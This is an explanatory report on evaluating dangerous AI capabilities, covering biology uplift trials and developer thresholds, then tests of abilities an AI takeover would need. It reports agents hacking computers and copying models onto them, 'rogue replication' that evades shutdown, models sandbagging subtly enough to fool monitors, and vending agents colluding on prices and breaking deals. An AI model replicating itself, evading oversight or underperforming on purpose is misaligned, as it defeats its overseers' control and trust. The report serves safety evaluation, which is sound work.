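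### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The benefit may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants' opinions support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the pieces and method, a step people can do entirely at a computer.

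The original study recorded 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempts. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%.

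If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, wrong choices evidently explain a good part of the failure.

Models with high scores on the written tests gave beginners in the trial wrong answers to questions that required no laboratory skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and the tests' questions evidently don't represent all the knowledge a beginner needs, or the way a beginner asks for it.

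It also makes the trial a poor guide to current models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Better advice in a transcript does not prove that a beginner would succeed in the laboratory. SecureBio also has an interest in the debate because it created the VCT.

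### Anthropic's two thresholds

Laboratory trials are too slow to guide most decisions about releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the 2025 trial was still running, and the trial's results came out six months after it ended. Developers therefore have to rely on written tests and other indirect evidence.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2.

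Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

The VCT is part of the evidence on the first threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, published in June, refers to it as a CB-1 evaluation in its list of changes. Hong and colleagues' result does not undermine this use, because a developer does not need proof of uplift to justify a safeguard. If models did badly on the VCT, Anthropic could argue that they lack knowledge a beginner would need. It cannot argue this when scores are high, and a trial of older models that could not rule out a doubling is not an adequate substitute. Leaving out a necessary safeguard could also help someone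 kill many people, which is far worse than inconveniencing biologists with an unnecessary one.

Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the first threshold no longer separates its recent models from one another. For new models, the harder decision is whether they have reached CB-2.

Neither the VCT nor a trial with beginners can show whether a model can do the work of a highly specialised expert on a problem nobody has solved, and nobody can safely check the model's answer by making a new weapon. Anthropic uses both automated tests of biological design and human-run evaluations. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision from outside, points out that the decision relied on labour-intensive evaluations.

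Testers need stronger evidence to conclude that a model falls short of CB-2 than to treat it as having reached CB-1, because they have to be confident that they have seen the best the model can do. Zhang found that models often did better alone than with a novice, which shows how a test that depends on human users can underestimate a model. Experts would probably get more out of the model, but they could also miss uses they haven't thought to try.

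## Taking power: tests of its component abilities

There is no harmless way to test a whole takeover of a country, whereas biologists can practise on a harmless virus. To judge whether an AI system could take power from people, evaluators therefore test separately the abilities that a takeover would probably require. They then have to work out what the results imply about the system's ability to carry out a takeover.

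### Breaking a takeover into parts

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of how the harm could happen. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a benchmark that tests four parts of this: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, running the model on it, and keeping access to it.

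To take power, a system that had copied itself onto a thousand computers would still need people to cooperate with it, and it would have to outmanoeuvre those who resisted. Researchers have tests for copying, persuading people, earning money and competing against opponents, but there is no obvious test for holding on to power for years against people who want it back.

These tests also don't measure whether a system would try to take power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability from propensity and measures only capability.

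### Copying itself

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%.

RepliBench's tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. The best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto new computers and keep access to them. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark that also tests whether copies persist, likewise found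 significant obstacles to lasting replication.

RepliBench scores each ability separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into another computer, copy a language model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. The table shows how often three Claude models completed each stage, counting only the runs that reached it.

| Stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
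|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control of the computer | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Finding the model's files | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying them | 23% | 86% | 100% |
| Starting the copy | 50% | 81% | 97% |
| Getting answers from the copy | 50% | 23% | 85% |
| Whole sequence | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Opus 4.5 did well at every stage except the last. If it had passed that stage as often as Opus 4.6 did, it would have completed the whole sequence in about 60% of runs instead of 16%. An average of separate test scores can hide a bottleneck like this, and overall success can jump once a developer removes it.

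The Claude models were copying Qwen, a model that anyone can download, because they had no access to their own weights, so the 81% does not show that Opus 4.6 could escape from Anthropic. Smaller Qwen models copied themselves in up to 33% of runs. In one demonstration, after a single instruction, a Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

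The researchers built the target computers with an easy weakness and no defences, and told the agent where to find each one. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable computers with powerful enough graphics processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The test therefore resembles the early cyber ranges more than the intrusion at Hugging Face. Even a system that did spread would have to compete with newer models running on far more computing power.

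### Persuading people

Persuasion tests are more realistic in one respect, because they use real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

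The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

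The advantage seems to have come from speed. The models replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Making that many claims is much harder in a meeting than in a text chat.

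Another experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

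Giving up 21 pence carries far less risk than obeying an illegal order. Someone trying to seize power has to persuade officials, soldiers or engineers to take serious personal risks against their colleagues' warnings. The participants were also strangers who had agreed to chat for money. But an AI system could talk to the same person every day for months, and nobody knows whether the effects would build up.

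### Earning money

A takeover would require money, and the best-known tests of whether AI can earn it involve vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated machine for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with dishonest suppliers. Most agent benchmarks end when a task or transaction is complete, but *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. This makes running a simulated business a better proxy for carrying out a long plan.

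Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, though this is not a measured human score. In a version with several competing agents, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures are not comparable, because competitors can undercut one another. The agents coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon went below it.

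Agents also run real vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven, which had total sales of just over $14,000. People restocked the machines for a fee when the agents asked. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year of the first machine at Anthropic's office. Anthropic considers a small office shop a good preliminary test of whether AI can acquire and manage economic resources.

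How much money an AI would need depends on the aim. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor that can run one of the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, $11,182 would keep one copy running for 8 to 15 months. The profits from a vending machine might therefore keep a small model running, but they would not buy influence over a government. These businesses also operated without anyone trying to close them down.

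### Planning against opponents

Strategy games do include opponents. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that they negotiate in private and nothing binds them to their promises. Meta's Cicero system, released in 2022, competed successfully against people. Its sister system, Diplodocus, played a version without conversation. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), professional players observe that Diplodocus often abandoned areas people would consider vital and took ground that was easier to defend.

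Cicero combined a language model with strategic reasoning designed for the game, so its success is weak evidence about general-purpose models. These have done worse in games like Civilization, where a player divides resources between technology, government, diplomacy, cities, expansion and the military. In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents misread the map, put urgent events ahead of long-term investment and failed to improve from one game to the next. The agents' only feedback was a final score, so they had no progress criterion, and Scholl would expect them to struggle without one. A better harness helped a good deal. The researchers' own system beat five others on average and did better in its fifth game than in its first.

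Crisis simulations come closer to politics. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) finds that recent models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. It also describes a 2024 study in which language models were much more aggressive than national security experts and could not take account of differences between opponents. This inability to distinguish between opponents would be a serious weakness in a real conflict, where success may depend on how one particular general reacts.

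Even the best of these games is far simpler than taking power. The rules list every legal move, all the players start with a recognised position, nobody can end the game by switching off a competitor, and players can lose repeatedly and start again.

### From parts to the whole

Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and a system has an 80% chance of completing each one. If the result of one step does not affect the chances of another, the system has an 11% chance of completing all ten (0.8¹⁰).

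If a system has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and makes 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Together, the calculations give a system that tries the ten-step plan 20 times a 90% chance of completing it at least once. But both calculations assume independence, which is a poor assumption.

The steps of a plan usually share causes of success and failure. If half of all targets are badly defended and half are well defended, a step that works 99% of the time against the first kind and 61% against the second still works 80% of the time on average. The chance of completing ten such steps is about 90% against a badly defended target and under 1% against a well-defended one, for an average of about 46%. If the steps were independent, the chance would be about 11%. Other links between steps lower the chance of completing the plan. For example,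 a theft that succeeds but sets off an alarm makes every later step harder.

Repeated attempts also share causes of failure. A plan that fails because of a fact about the world, such as an army that will not take orders from a machine, will fail every time. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of being one that always works and a 99% chance of being one that never does. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is then 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. METR's data show a milder version of this pattern. Among tasks of a given length, GPT-5 always succeeded on some and always failed on others. Switching models may not help much either, because Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success across tasks.

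A failed attempt also changes the odds of the next one. People who discover a failed coup arrest the plotters and tighten security, which makes any second attempt harder. Attackers can also learn from failure, as the agents at Hugging Face did by sharing their discoveries. The calculation for repeated attempts is therefore a very poor fit for the takeover itself, but it suits the parts where failure does the attacker little harm and is hard to notice, such as looking for one careless employee among thousands.

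A 50% success rate, the usual threshold for time horizons, is the wrong standard for both calculations. A system with a 50% chance of success at each of ten independent steps would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance of completing all ten, it needs a 93% chance at each step. If it needs only one success in 100 independent attempts, a 0.7% chance per attempt gives it even odds.

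These differences are large when converted into time horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of one month (167 working hours) and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example would have a 93% horizon of only about eight hours and a 0.7% horizon of about 300 months. Nobody can measure success rates at either extreme well enough to trust these figures, but they show how little we can infer from a 50% horizon about success on a long plan or over a large number of attempts.

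The same issue affects RepliBench. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt could reach 50% on that measure.

### One month as a danger line

METR gives two arguments for its suggestion that a one-month horizon could mark the ability to cause catastrophic harm. First, Kwa and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote that an AI system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for each task would exceed people at founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to become useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how an unfamiliar organisation works, as an employee does.

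Ngo's argument is about tasks of every kind, but METR's horizon covers mainly software. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that different abilities have tended to improve together, so a system with a long software horizon may be capable in many other ways. The component tests give limited support for that. Models already persuade better than experts in short text chats, but their horizons are far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. It is also unclear what a persuasion horizon would mean, since winning over a general differs from a 14-minute chat in more than length.

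A one-month threshold could also be too high or too low. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage within days, and nobody had measured a one-month horizon for any model at the time. That attack was far from catastrophic, but it shows that harm does not depend on how long the work would take a person. The threshold could be too low because no person could take over a country with a month's work. Politicians and generals spend years building alliances, with thousands of people helping them.

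The best reply to the objection that a month is too short is that many copies of a model could share the work. A thousand copies working for a month would do more than 80 years of work. But somebody has to divide the project into month-long pieces, notice which ones have failed and change the plan. Scholl doubts that software tasks and the conquest of humanity belong on one scale, and those doubts apply more to this planning than to the month-long pieces.

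Kwa and colleagues claim only that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm at this level. That is a good reason for caution, but forecasters can't use it to predict when such harm would occur. If software horizons keep doubling at the recent pace, they will reach a month around mid-2027. Evaluators could treat that as a deadline for much better tests of persuasion, planning and evasion, whether or not anything dangerous happens then.

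### Arguing that a model cannot succeed

Component tests can also provide reassurance. A model that lacks an ability required by every route to a takeover cannot take over, however well it does at everything else. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's results supported a modest argument of this kind, since models that could not keep access to new computers were unlikely to spread across the internet.

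Such an argument can become outdated quickly. In Air and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, failed all 85 attempts at the task. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 12 of 36. A developer that relied on the first result would have had to repeat the test for every new model and account for improvements in harnesses between releases.

Repeated failure also doesn't rule out occasional success. After 85 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that made 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out even a 1% success rate would take about 300 failures in a row.

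The model may also have underperformed on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can do this when asked to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. The institute searched over 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for reasoning about deliberate underperformance and found none, but its monitor could only check reasoning that the models wrote down.

The hardest objection to answer is that the threat model may omit a route. Air and colleagues expected agents to copy the model's files from one computer to the other. Some agents instead downloaded a public copy from the internet, without anyone suggesting it. A model that failed every test of copying files could still have replicated this way.

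People can also do tasks for a model that it cannot do itself. Andon Labs' agents cannot fill a vending machine, so they ask people to do it. Similarly, a system that cannot pass an identity check might persuade or pay a person to pass it.

Some routes to power do not require self-replication. A leader who uses AI to take power wants the system to keep running, so it never has to steal its own weights or hide from its owner. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the companies that control the most persuasive models gain influence by choosing which positions the models argue for. A model that fails a replication test could still be used in either way.

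Developers now rely less on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic stopped using it as a trigger for stronger safeguards in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

The argument that a model cannot take power because it lacks a certain ability is stronger when many routes to power depend on that ability. Being unable to keep to a plan for months while opponents respond is stronger evidence than being unable to copy files, because it is harder to see how a takeover could succeed without sustained planning. But this ability is also harder to test, and a person working with the model could do the planning instead. Evaluators can therefore argue fairly convincingly that a particular model, working alone, would fail on a particular route, but they would need a complete list of routes to claim that none exists.
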